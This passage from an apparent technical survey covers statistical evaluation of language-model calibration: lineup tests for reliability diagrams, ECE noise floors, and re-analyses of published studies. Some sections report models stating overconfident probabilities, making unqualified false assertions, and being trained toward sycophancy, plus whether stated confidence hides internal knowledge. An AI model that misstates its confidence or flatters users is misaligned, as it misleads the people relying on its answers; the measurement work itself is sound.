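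The design of the plot also affects what viewers can detect. In *Graphical Tests for Power Comparison of Competing Designs*, Hofmann, Follett and colleagues (2012) proposed comparing designs by showing the same data in lineups of different forms and counting correct picks. When Loy and colleagues drew one dataset as dots, viewers picked the real plot in 11 of 330 evaluations, compared with 147 of 324 when the same data were drawn as box plots. They suggest that the box plots drew attention to outliers.

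### A lineup for a reliability diagram

A literature search found no published lineup of reliability diagrams. The closest study is *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022), in which data scientists who routinely analyse calibration thought aloud while using an interactive diagram. The study gathered their opinions on the tool and did not hide a real diagram among simulated ones. But the lineup protocol is easy to adapt. These are the steps for the five-level model with 100 answers per level.

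1. Write down the question, the number of viewers and the rule for rejecting calibration. A suitable question is "Which plot is most different from the others?"
2. Keep the model's 500 stated confidences, discard the grades and draw new outcomes from the confidences, as in the noise-floor simulation. Repeat this 19 times to make 19 simulated datasets.
3. Draw all 20 diagrams with the same code, bins, axes and marker sizes. Leave out titles, scores and the model's name. If the binning method depends on which answers were right, run it separately on each dataset.
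4. Let software choose the position of the real diagram and store it where neither the viewers nor the person running the session can see it.
5. Show the lineup to people who have not seen the real diagram. Record each pick and the reason for it, then reveal the position.

The second step is simpler than in most applications because, under perfect calibration, each answer's stated confidence is its probability of being correct. A null hypothesis usually leaves some quantities unknown, such as the amount of noise in a regression, which the analyst has to estimate or work around. But the simulation treats answers as independent, so if the benchmark contains groups of related questions, viewers may pick a calibrated model's diagram just because it is more erratic than the simulated ones.

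The lineup separates the two samples that produced identical diagrams. With 500 answers, about five of the 19 null plots would typically have a higher ECE than the real plot's 3.8 points, and the highest would be a little over 5. A viewer who always picked the plot with the highest ECE would choose the real one less than 1% of the time. With 5,000 answers, the real plot looks the same, but the highest ECE among the null plots would typically be about 1.7 points. The reader who saw overconfidence at the top would have to pick the real plot out from 19 much tidier ones, which a careful viewer should be able to do.

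Viewers can find the real plot only if the gaps between accuracy and confidence are large enough to see. If a panel is 4 centimetres tall and its axis runs from 0 to 100%, a gap of 4 points is 1.6 millimetres. Plotting accuracy minus confidence on an axis from −15 to +15 points makes the same gap about 5 millimetres. But equal gaps still look equally important, although a gap at 95% confidence is stronger evidence of miscalibration than the same gap at 55%. Dividing each gap by its expected noise would correct this, but viewers would no longer see the gap's size in percentage points. The evaluator should choose one of these designs before seeing the real data.

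A lineup cannot show whether equal-width or equal-mass bins are better, but its false-alarm rate is correct with either, because the null plots use the same bins as the real one. Two people who disagree about binning could each make a lineup, but they should show the two lineups to different viewers and correct for running two tests.

### Comparing two models

A lineup can also test whether two models that answered the same questions differ. Each panel shows one calibration curve per model. To make a null plot, the evaluator tosses a coin for each question and, on heads, swaps the two models' records. A record is a stated confidence and its grade, which must stay together. For example, if model A was wrong at 95% confidence and model B was right at 75%, a swap gives A the right answer at 75% and B the wrong one at 95%. Each group of related questions should share one coin toss.

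Suppose A and B report similar confidences, but A is overconfident by 4 points at every level and B is underconfident by 4 points. In the real panel, A's curve is below the diagonal and B's is above it. Swapping mixes their records, so both curves in a null plot stay close to the diagonal, apart from noise.

The null hypothesis in this test is that the two models' records are interchangeable, which is a stronger assumption than equal calibration. If both models are perfectly calibrated but A is usually 90% confident and B usually 60%, the real panel may stand out because the two models' points are in different places. Viewers' reasons for their picks can help identify such cases. A correct pick shows that the models differ, but a claim that they differ in calibration needs further evidence, such as a confidence band for each curve.

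### Planted plots

If nobody picks the real plot, either the model is close to calibrated or the viewers could not see the problem. An evaluator can measure how often viewers miss miscalibration by planting plots with a known amount of it in other lineups. To simulate a model that is overconfident by 8 points, the evaluator marks answers at 95% confidence correct with probability 0.87, those at 85% with probability 0.77, and so on. The share of lineups in which viewers find the planted plot is their power to detect that error.

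By a rough calculation for the five-level confidences and 500 answers, a viewer who always picks the panel in which accuracy is furthest below confidence overall would find the real plot about 60% of the time if the model is overconfident by 4 points at every level. If the model is overconfident by 8 points, the viewer would find it about 98% of the time. Real viewers will probably do worse, because they don't know in advance to look for overconfidence.

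The planted errors should include different shapes, such as overconfidence only at the top level and gaps that alternate in sign. Some lineups should contain only null plots. Li and colleagues used 36 of these, with 720 evaluations, to estimate how unevenly viewers pick among plots when all of them are null. They also gave each person two very easy lineups and excluded the 11 of 454 people who were clearly not making an honest effort. An evaluator can mix all these lineups with the real one in random order, as long as each viewer sees the real plot only once.

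When viewers fail to pick out the real plot, their results on planted plots can support a limited claim of good calibration. If they detect planted 8-point overconfidence at least 95% of the time but do not pick the real plot, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that the model is overconfident by 8 points at every level. This does not rule out errors of other shapes. Showing that viewers are this reliable also takes many trials, since even 59 successes in 59 independent trials only just show that the detection rate is above 95%.

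### Objections and costs

Numerical tests for calibration are cheaper than lineups and often more sensitive. Li and colleagues say that nobody would use a lineup where an adequate conventional test is available. The chi-square test is enough if the only question is whether the five-level model is perfectly calibrated. A lineup is more useful when people disagree about a pattern they noticed in the plot. A test chosen to fit that pattern would be biased, but new viewers can judge the plot without knowing what anyone else saw.

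A correct pick also does not prove that the pattern someone described is real. Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, point out that noise can produce interesting patterns, so a lineup result does not show whether a pattern is visible in the real plot. For example, all 20 panels might appear to show overconfidence at the top confidence level, and viewers might pick the real one because of an odd point at 65%. The evaluator should therefore record viewers' reasons. If most viewers who pick the real plot mention the top level, that supports the reader who saw overconfidence there, although only the pick has a known error rate.

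Lineups take little of viewers' time. In the ten experiments that Majumder and colleagues combined, people took about 45 seconds per lineup, so 20 viewers judging one lineup each would need about 15 minutes in total. Adding planted plots multiplies this time, and a thorough study of power could take many hours. It would be reasonable to do such a study once for a standard diagram design and sample size, and then reuse the results.

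AI systems could make the process cheaper still. Li and colleagues expected computer-vision models to eventually replace paid viewers of residual plots, but the literature search found no study that used an AI system to view lineups of reliability diagrams. The 1-in-20 false-alarm rate would also apply to an AI viewer, provided it had no access to the real plot's position and had not seen the diagram before. Researchers would have to measure its power with planted plots, and could not count repeated picks by the same system as picks by independent viewers. An AI viewer that read the coordinates from the image and computed a score would in effect be running a numerical test, and its picks would be little evidence of what people see in the diagram.

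## Published calibration claims about language models, re-read with error bars

Published reliability diagrams for language models often lack consistency bars and confidence bands. A reader who knows the number of questions and bins can still estimate how much of a result could be noise. With n questions in B equal-mass bins, the noise floor is about $0.8\sqrt{vB/n}$, where v is the average of C(1 − C) over the answers. On hard multiple-choice tests, v is around 0.2, so with ten bins a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 3.6 points on 1,000 questions and 11 points on 100.

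### Multiple-choice questions in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on lettered multiple-choice questions. They charted the probabilities the models assigned to the letters, using ten equal-mass bins and no error bars, and concluded that the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

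Their charts, unlike their ECEs, include the probabilities of all the options. On a four-option test, only a quarter of these probabilities belong to answers the model chose. Most of the chosen answers' probabilities are high, so they fall in roughly the top two or three of the ten bins. The other bins mostly show how often the options the model didn't choose are correct.

Including the rejected options also lowers the calibration error. The four probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one option is correct, so if a model is overconfident by 10 points in its chosen answers, it must be underconfident by a total of 10 points across the other three options. The average gap over the four options is then 20/4 = 5 points, half the gap that matters to a user. Kadavath and colleagues note that using only the chosen answers makes their ECEs larger.

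Their finding that calibration improves with model size is fairly secure. It held in almost all their comparisons, including one that pooled the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-bench. That pool has tens of thousands of questions, so its noise floor is under 1 point.

They also plotted ECE against accuracy for each BIG-bench task and saw no noticeable correlation. This is much weaker evidence, because even a calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 11 points on a task with 100 questions, so noise in the small tasks could easily hide a real relationship.

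Readers can interpret a chart of true/false questions in the same two ways as the five-level model's diagram. Kadavath and colleagues describe the largest model as "very well-calibrated except near the tails, where it is overconfident".

### Predicting whether the model knows the answer

Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model to predict whether it knows an answer. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share that were correct as the target. They trained one predictor on trivia questions alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction and short Python programs. Neither predictor's training included the school mathematics problems.

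| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Word prediction | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

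On word prediction, the predictor trained on trivia had a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from a constant prediction of 50%. Noise cannot explain the gap, because a squared error between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so even with 100 questions, 0.431 would be more than three standard errors above 0.25. The predictor gave uniformly low probabilities on a task the model could often do.

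The same predictor separated right answers from wrong ones better on arithmetic than on trivia, but its Brier score was worse. The claim that the model "knows what it knows" therefore held on arithmetic only for discrimination, because the predictor's ranking of answers carried over to the new task but the calibration of its probabilities did not.

These Brier scores are hard to compare with those in other papers because Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. If exactly 60% were right, a prediction of 0.6 would be perfect, but it would score (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 instead of 0 because the question counts as known.

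One experiment tested whether the predictor had learned more than the general difficulty of each question. It used predictors trained for two models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training text, and compared them on trivia questions that only one model answered correctly. A's predictor averaged 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. B's predictor averaged 0.409 on the first set and 0.477 on the second.

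The paper gives no error bars for these averages, but we can bound the errors using the counts. A prediction between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of each difference is at most 2.6 points. The differences are 5.5 and 6.8 points, which is more than two standard errors even in this worst case, and about four or five if the standard deviation is a more typical 0.25. The model-specific part is therefore small but probably real.

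### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The two reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are probably the best known for a language model. One shows the pre-trained model, which had only learned to predict text. The other shows the same model after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards replies people prefer. Both use the model's probabilities for all four answer options on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The printed ECE is 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. The report does not give the size of the subset or an interval for either value.

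The increase in ECE is too large to be noise. Even on just 500 questions, a calibrated model with confidences typical of 86% accuracy would have an ECE of roughly 1 to 3 points, depending on whether the ECE covers all four options or only the chosen one. If it covers all four, as the diagrams do, the post-trained model's ECE of 7.4 points could mean that it is overconfident by about 15 points in the answers it chose.

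OpenAI calls the pre-trained model "highly calibrated", and its ECE of 0.7 points supports this even without a sample size. Noise raises ECE, so a score this low suggests that both the noise and the miscalibration were small, unless errors cancelled inside the bins. An equivalence test with a stated margin would still require the number of answers in each bin.

Some of the miscalibration caused by post-training may be easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that their own RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. This divides the log-probabilities by 2.5, which pulls extreme confidences towards the middle. With two options, a confidence of 99% becomes 86%. The same setting worked on all three tests, which suggests that post-training had exaggerated the confidences fairly uniformly. "Largely" is a judgement by eye from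 the curves, and whether the same correction would work for GPT-4 is unknown.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on questions from the US medical licensing exam. On answers with an average confidence of about 96%, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%. Ten answers at that confidence level would be enough to show that GPT-3.5 was overconfident. GPT-4's 3-point gap would fall outside a 95% consistency bar only with about 160 answers or more. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways can't establish that.

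### Which stage of training does the damage

OpenAI compared only the start and the end of post-training, so its diagrams do not show which stage made calibration worse. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measures ECE at each stage for smaller models. Calibration became much worse during instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies to instructions. Three rounds of RLHF afterwards did not make it significantly worse. This is some evidence that RLHF does not cause all of the loss of calibration.

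Supervised training can also improve calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained in three ways on the same data, covering seven benchmarks. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, and further supervised training gave an average ECE of 3.4 points and an AUROC of 0.879. With ten bins and about 900 questions, a calibrated model would have an ECE of 3.4 points from sampling noise alone. Averaging over benchmarks does not remove this noise, so the trained model may be better calibrated than its ECE suggests.

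Further reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the paper attributes this to higher accuracy. If a model's stated confidence stays at 95% while its accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, its ECE halves.

### A reported collapse

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user when the user is wrong. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training a model to be sycophantic makes it less calibrated. He used reinforcement learning to reward an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using words such as "definitely". For comparison, he also tested the original model and a version trained on correct answers. Each model answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions, and he sorted the probabilities the models assigned to their chosen letters into 11 equal-mass bins. He then recalibrated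 each model on 200 questions and tested it on the other 800.

| Model | ECE (points) | 95% bootstrap interval | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 6.0 |
| Trained on correct answers | 9.9 | 8.1 to 13.0 | 3.7 |
| Trained to be sycophantic | 10.3 | 8.2 to 13.5 | 4.2 |

All three models are clearly miscalibrated, since the noise floor is a little under 4 points. But the sycophantic model's ECE is only 0.6 points above the original's, and the intervals overlap almost completely. If the training had no effect on calibration, the sycophantic model would still have the highest ECE of the three about one time in three.

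Sahoo says that the difference is not statistically significant. The "collapse" in the title is his prediction of where the trend is heading.

His p-value of 0.38 may overstate the evidence for a difference. Bootstrap intervals for ECE sit too high, but their widths roughly indicate the noise. They imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for each ECE, or 1.9 for the difference between two independent ones. Chance alone would then produce a difference of at least 0.6 points in either direction about three times in four, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.75. The published value is half that, as a one-sided test would give, although the paper describes the test as two-sided.

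The test also ignores that both models answered the same questions. A paired test, which swaps the two models' records question by question, would remove the noise they share. If their ECEs had a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6 points, so the observed difference would still be only one standard deviation.

Pairing matters even more for planning a larger study. Sahoo estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 questions would detect a difference of 0.6 points with 80% probability. That is about right for a paired test with a correlation of 0.9, but an unpaired test would need nearly 80,000 questions.

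The recalibrated scores do not support the claim that sycophancy leaves a residual error that recalibration cannot remove. With 800 questions and 11 bins, a perfectly calibrated model would still show a measured error of about 4.2 points, so the recalibrated scores of 3.7 and 4.2 are not evidence of remaining miscalibration. The original model, which had no sycophancy training, had the largest error after recalibration.

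These results don't show that sycophancy training is harmless. A rough 90% interval for the change in ECE runs from a decrease of 2.5 points to an increase of 3.7. The training may also have been too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts that Sahoo sampled, and he recommends longer or more direct training.

### Calibration of meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests whether agreement among a model's sampled replies is a calibrated measure of confidence in an answer's meaning. A second language model groups the replies by meaning. The largest group's share of the replies is the confidence, and the answer counts as correct if that group matches the reference answer.

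They also offer a theory of when this confidence should be calibrated. Suppose whenever a model gives 70% of its probability to one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict text better by making all the wordings of that meaning a little less likely. Pre-training rewards better prediction, so it should remove such errors if the model can easily learn the correction. But to apply the correction, the model must be able to tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each meaning.

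The theory predicts that pre-trained models are calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence. It does not predict calibration after post-training, because post-training no longer rewards predicting text. It also does not predict calibration when a model reasons step by step, because the model may not be able to predict its answer until it has worked through the problem.

The researchers tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, with and without post-training, on four sets of questions and in three styles of reply. Only the models without post-training were reliably well calibrated, and only when they answered directly. This agrees with the GPT-4 diagrams, although the confidence signal is different.

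The scores are smooth ECEs with a fixed bandwidth, so a low score for one model is weaker evidence than the repeated difference between pre-trained and post-trained models. Results from related models on the same questions are not independent, but that difference appears across several model families and datasets.

Estimating confidence from a limited number of samples also introduces a bias. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one will make up 62% of ten samples on average, and 56% of fifty. The model will look overconfident even if it is perfectly calibrated. This bias is largest for models whose answers vary a lot. Post-training tends to make answers less varied, so the bias should make pre-trained models look worse calibrated, and it cannot easily explain why they looked better.

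### Overconfidence in recent models

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked eight models for an answer and a percentage confidence on the first 1,000 questions of MMMU-Pro, a test that combines text with images. Each question had ten options. All eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 10.8 points over ten equal-width bins and a mean confidence 10.1 points above its accuracy. The largest gap for any model was 59.6 points.

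The study gives no intervals for these figures, but no reasonable interval would change the conclusion. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy is about 1.5 points, so a 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's gap would run from about 7 to 13 points. The choice of bins also matters little, because ECE can never be smaller than this gap, which accounts for 10.1 of the 10.8 points.

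How far the result generalises is less certain. The first 1,000 questions are not a random sample, so the sampling error does not cover any difference between them and the rest of the test. The same study's text-only test limited justifications to 30 words, and a model with more room to reason might assess itself differently. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since then.

Missing answers can matter more than sampling noise. On the text-only test, Claude Sonnet 5 gave usable outputs for 7,561 of 8,000 questions and was right on 87.3% of those, with a standard error of 0.4 points. If all the missing answers were wrong, its accuracy would be 82.5%. A calibration estimate based only on the usable outputs would not account for this difference.

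*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports an experiment in which models stated their confidence before attempting a task. On 1,140 Python tasks, every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated how often it would succeed. The paper compares mean confidence with the success rate, a comparison that needs no bins and has no noise floor. It also gives 95% intervals for AUROC, and most models discriminated better than chance.

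Trends are harder to establish. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell steadily across Claude models of increasing general ability, but saw no trend in the other two families. If five models were ordered at random, overconfidence would fall steadily one time in 120. Three families and two measures give six chances to find such a fall, so at least one would appear by luck about one time in twenty.

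Experience did not eliminate the overconfidence. In another experiment, each model received a series of nine tasks, chosen so that it could do half of them, and saw the results of those it attempted. Its average predicted success rate stayed above 50% over 512 series. On 500 longer programming tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Claude models had shown the improving trend when they made predictions in advance. Anyone who claims that a family of models is becoming better calibrated therefore needs to state at what point the model gives its confidence.

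### Model reports without calibration results

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results for nine releases: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They name the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception that later releases did not follow. They describe their review as illustrative, not complete, and say they may have missed isolated cases. Even if they had picked the nine reports at random, finding no calibration results would be compatible with up to 28% of all reports containing them.

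Calibration is feasible to measure, so the gap is in reporting. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with public benchmarks and ordinary access to the model. Developers already grade thousands of answers for the benchmark scores in their reports. Where a test has clear right and wrong answers, they would only need to record the model's confidence in each answer.

### Settled and open disputes

| Claim | Confidence signal | Questions and method | Published interval | Does it clear the noise? |
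|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models are calibrated on multiple-choice questions (Kadavath and colleagues) | Token probability | Several tests, ten equal-mass bins | None | Closeness is plausible but has no stated margin |
| Post-training made GPT-4 less calibrated (OpenAI) | Token probability | MMLU subset of unstated size | None | Yes |
| Sycophancy training harms calibration (Sahoo) | Token probability | 1,000 questions, 11 equal-mass bins | Bootstrap, for ECE | No |
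| Pre-trained models are calibrated about meanings (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*) | Agreement among samples | Four datasets, smooth ECE | Not needed for the main contrast, which recurs across models | Probably, for the contrast with post-trained models |
| Eight recent models are overconfident on MMMU-Pro (Choi and colleagues) | Stated percentage | 1,000 questions, ten equal-width bins | None for ECE | Yes |
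| Models overestimate their success at coding (Barkan and colleagues) | Percentage stated in advance | 1,140 tasks, no bins | 95%, for AUROC | Yes, but the trends are less certain |

The settled claims are about gaps of 7 points or more, which would remain under any reasonable estimator. The open ones are mostly about differences of a few points or whether a model is close to calibrated. To check these, a reader needs each answer's confidence and grade, or at least the number of answers and the number correct in each bin.

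Some of the disputes could still be settled. Sahoo has published his code, so another researcher could repeat the training, test the models on more questions and compare them in pairs. Choi and colleagues have released selected model outputs, which others can analyse with different estimators. OpenAI never released GPT-4's pre-trained model to the public, so the margin for that model will probably stay unknown unless OpenAI publishes the counts behind its diagram.

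## Experiments that change how confidence and correctness are obtained

An interval for ECE shows how much the score could change with a different sample of questions. It does not cover the choice of confidence signal, the wording of the request or grading errors, and these can change the score far more than sampling noise does.

### The same questions with different signals

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models on three sets of open questions. They drew 50 answers to each question, each with the model's confidence stated as a percentage, and had GPT-5.4 group the answers by meaning. They then computed ECE twice, once using the average stated confidence and once using the share of answers in the largest group. The table shows two of the models on SimpleQA (short factual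 questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), with ECE in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated percentage | ECE, agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SimpleQA | 33.6% | 51.5 | 19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SimpleQA | 48.2% | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Humanity's Last Exam | 10.1% | 68.0 | 47.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam | 20.5% | 45.6 | 45.7 |

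On SimpleQA, Claude is better calibrated than GPT-5.4 when confidence is what the model states, but worse when confidence is measured by how often the model's repeated answers agree. Each model answered more than 4,000 of these questions, so the noise floor is below 2 points and cannot explain the reversal. Claude's answers agreed 84% of the time on average but were right 48% of the time, so it often repeated the same wrong answer.

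Wang and colleagues counted any reply without a readable percentage as 100% confident, which probably makes stated confidence look worse in the comparison than it is.

The usual way to compute agreement is to pick the most common answer and measure its share of the same samples, which overstates confidence when a model's answers vary. To avoid this bias, Wang and colleagues also tried picking the most common answer from 25 samples and measuring its share of the other 25.

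This held-out method gave a lower ECE for all 15 combinations of model and question set. Wang and colleagues resampled whole questions and compared both methods on each resample, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 11 of the 15. The differences were small. For Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell by 1.7 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 1.9. It fell by more, about 5 points for most models, on questions where the two most common answers were nearly tied.

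These models are overconfident, so anything that lowers their confidence tends to lower ECE. A lower ECE therefore does not necessarily mean a better estimate here. Wang and colleagues prove that for some moderately close questions, the held-out score is lower but further from what unlimited samples would give.

The grouping step could matter more, but GPT-5.4 did all of it, so the experiment does not measure its effect. Suppose ten samples contain "New York City" five times, "New York" three times and "Boston" twice. Confidence is 80% if the judge treats the first two as the same answer and 50% if it separates them. GPT-5.4 was also one of the five models under test.

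### A low ECE from a weak signal

Recalibration further complicates such comparisons. Ghosh and colleagues found that, on 842 matched questions, stated confidence had the lowest ECE and sample agreement had the best Brier score. They had predicted before the study that agreement would be the best calibrated signal. A probe ranked between the two on every measure, with an ECE of 5.0 points and a Brier score of 0.152.

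For the "stated confidence" in this comparison, the models chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", rather than giving a percentage. Ghosh and colleagues turned the labels into probabilities and recalibrated them for each combination of model and question set. Recalibration pulls a signal that is only weakly related to correctness towards the base rate, and these confidences ended up there. The same models' raw percentages were mostly 90 or higher, although the models answered only 28% of the matched questions correctly. If their replies to these questions were typical, the raw percentages would have an ECE of at least 50 points.

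It is also uncertain whether stated confidence is better calibrated than the probe. Their ECEs are 3.7 and 5.0 points with 15 equal-width bins, but 3.3 and 3.4 with ten. On a sample of this size, even a calibrated signal would have an ECE of 2 to 3 points by chance. The difference in Brier score between stated confidence and agreement does not depend on the choice of bins.

### Changing the question or the scale

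Ghosh and colleagues asked the same models for their confidence in three ways: as a percentage, as one of the five labels, and as a bet. In the bet, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and passing scored 0, so answering was worthwhile only if the model had more than a two-thirds chance of being right. The three replies should rank questions similarly if they come from one inner estimate, but the rank correlation was 0.13 between percentages and labels, 0.25 between labels and bets, and −0.07 between percentages and bets. When the models stated a confidence of 90% or more, they passed on the bet 27% of the time.

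Even the range of the scale affects calibration. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that models asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 mostly repeat a few numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, and 79% of those answers were correct. On a scale from 0 to 20, the equivalents of 90% and 95% are 18 and 19, which are less obvious choices. Dai and Wang converted the replies back to probabilities and found that the shorter scale lowered ECE by 2 to 4 points for all six of their main models, while accuracy barely changed.

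Most of that gain may depend on the bins. For two of the models, Dai and Wang also report equal-mass bins on MMLU.

| Model | Bins | ECE, 0–100 scale | ECE, 0–20 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Equal-width | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Equal-mass | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal-width | 11.5 | 8.2 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal-mass | 7.8 | 7.5 |

With equal-mass bins the improvement shrinks to 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from noise on 1,000 questions. Neither set of bins is clearly right for such clustered confidences. But the shorter scale slightly improved a measure of discrimination that Dai and Wang borrowed from psychology, so it may have a real benefit.

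A badly chosen scale had a larger effect. When the scale started at 60, with 60 meaning no confidence, GPT-5.2's ECE doubled from 8 to 16 points, and the other five models' ECEs rose by 4 to 8 points. The ECE for stated confidence therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### Stated confidence and internal confidence

Whether a model's stated confidence is honest depends on how it compares with what the model represents internally. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied this in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model read relevant articles, reasoned in writing, and gave an answer with a probability. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity to predict whether each forecast would be correct.

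On 302 test questions with ten forecasts each, the probe's ECE was 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true 44% of the time. These results alone do not show that the model had the right probabilities internally but stated different ones.

The probe had a lower ECE than the stated probabilities but almost the same AUROC, about 0.76, so it was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. Its numbers were better calibrated because it was trained on which forecasts were correct. A simple table that replaced 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% would make a similar correction without using the model's internals. The lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that the model had a calibrated estimate of its own.

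In a separate test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues did recalibrate the stated confidence before comparing it with the probe. For a model they had trained to state calibrated confidence, the recalibrated percentages had a lower ECE than the probe (12.5 points against 14.3), but the probe was still better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

Better evidence of unstated knowledge comes from GLM-4.5-Air, a model without special training in forecasting. The probe had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the model's stated confidence. After Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the written reasoning had already revealed a probability, the probe still had an advantage, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.15 for the difference. Rescaling the stated confidence could not close that gap, so the model's internal activity contained information about correctness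 that its stated confidence left out. For a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the corresponding interval included zero.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed one article at a time from what the forecaster read, or inserted a misleading one, and recorded how the stated probability and the probe's output changed. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of 1,792 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between the sizes of the changes. The stated probability therefore seems to be connected to whatever the probe measures.

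The written reasoning was less reliable. In 107 of the 460 cases where removing an article shifted the forecast by more than 5 points, the reasoning did not change beyond its normal variation. These cases show a mismatch between the forecast and its explanation, not between stated and internal confidence.

A model that contains information it doesn't use is not necessarily dishonest. To show that it misstates its belief, researchers would need evidence that it uses the internal estimate to make choices, such as whether to answer, while giving the user a different one.

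### Measuring honesty from behaviour

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, avoid the question of inner belief. Their Epistemic Honesty Quotient uses 3,000 questions that a model should usually be unable to answer. These concern invented people and places, events after the model's training data ended, very obscure facts, and documents with the relevant detail blacked out. The quotient combines three scores:

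- Restraint is the share of questions on which the model declines to answer or qualifies its answer.
- Avoidance of false assertion is the share on which it does not give a wrong answer without qualification.
- Calibration is 1 minus the ECE, computed only on unqualified answers.

| Model | Restraint | Avoids false assertion | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
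| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the second-best calibration of the 14 models in the study, yet it made false statements without qualification on 63% of the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku is less well calibrated on the questions it answers, but it answers few of them. An evaluator who looked only at calibration would prefer GPT-5.4-mini, even though it misleads users more often on these questions.

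The first two scores overlap by design. They differ only by the share of questions the model answers correctly without qualification, which is 10% for Claude 5 Sonnet and 3% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Together they make up 75% of the weight in the overall quotient, so the quotient mostly rewards restraint. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and describe the weights as a value judgement.

They left declined questions out of the calibration score because including them would have counted some appropriate caution as extreme overconfidence. The models had been told to report a confidence of 0 when they gave no answer, but they did so in only 7% to 80% of such cases, depending on the model. Some models instead reported 95% or more, apparently as their confidence that declining was right.

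A drawback of the exclusion is that each model's behaviour in effect determines which questions count towards its calibration. No answer about an invented person can be right, so on those questions the calibration score is 1 minus the model's average confidence in its false answers. The quotient measures a useful kind of behaviour, but it cannot distinguish a model that believes a falsehood from one that knowingly makes it up.

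### Errors that confidence does not reveal

A perfect reliability diagram can hide errors that are easy to predict from the question. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, but always fails on questions that require converting minutes and hours. Its ECE is zero, yet users should have no confidence in its answers to conversion questions and could rely completely on its other answers.

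Dey and colleagues call their method RADAR, for Repair, Adopt, and Diagnose After Recalibration. It divides the expected Brier score into three parts:

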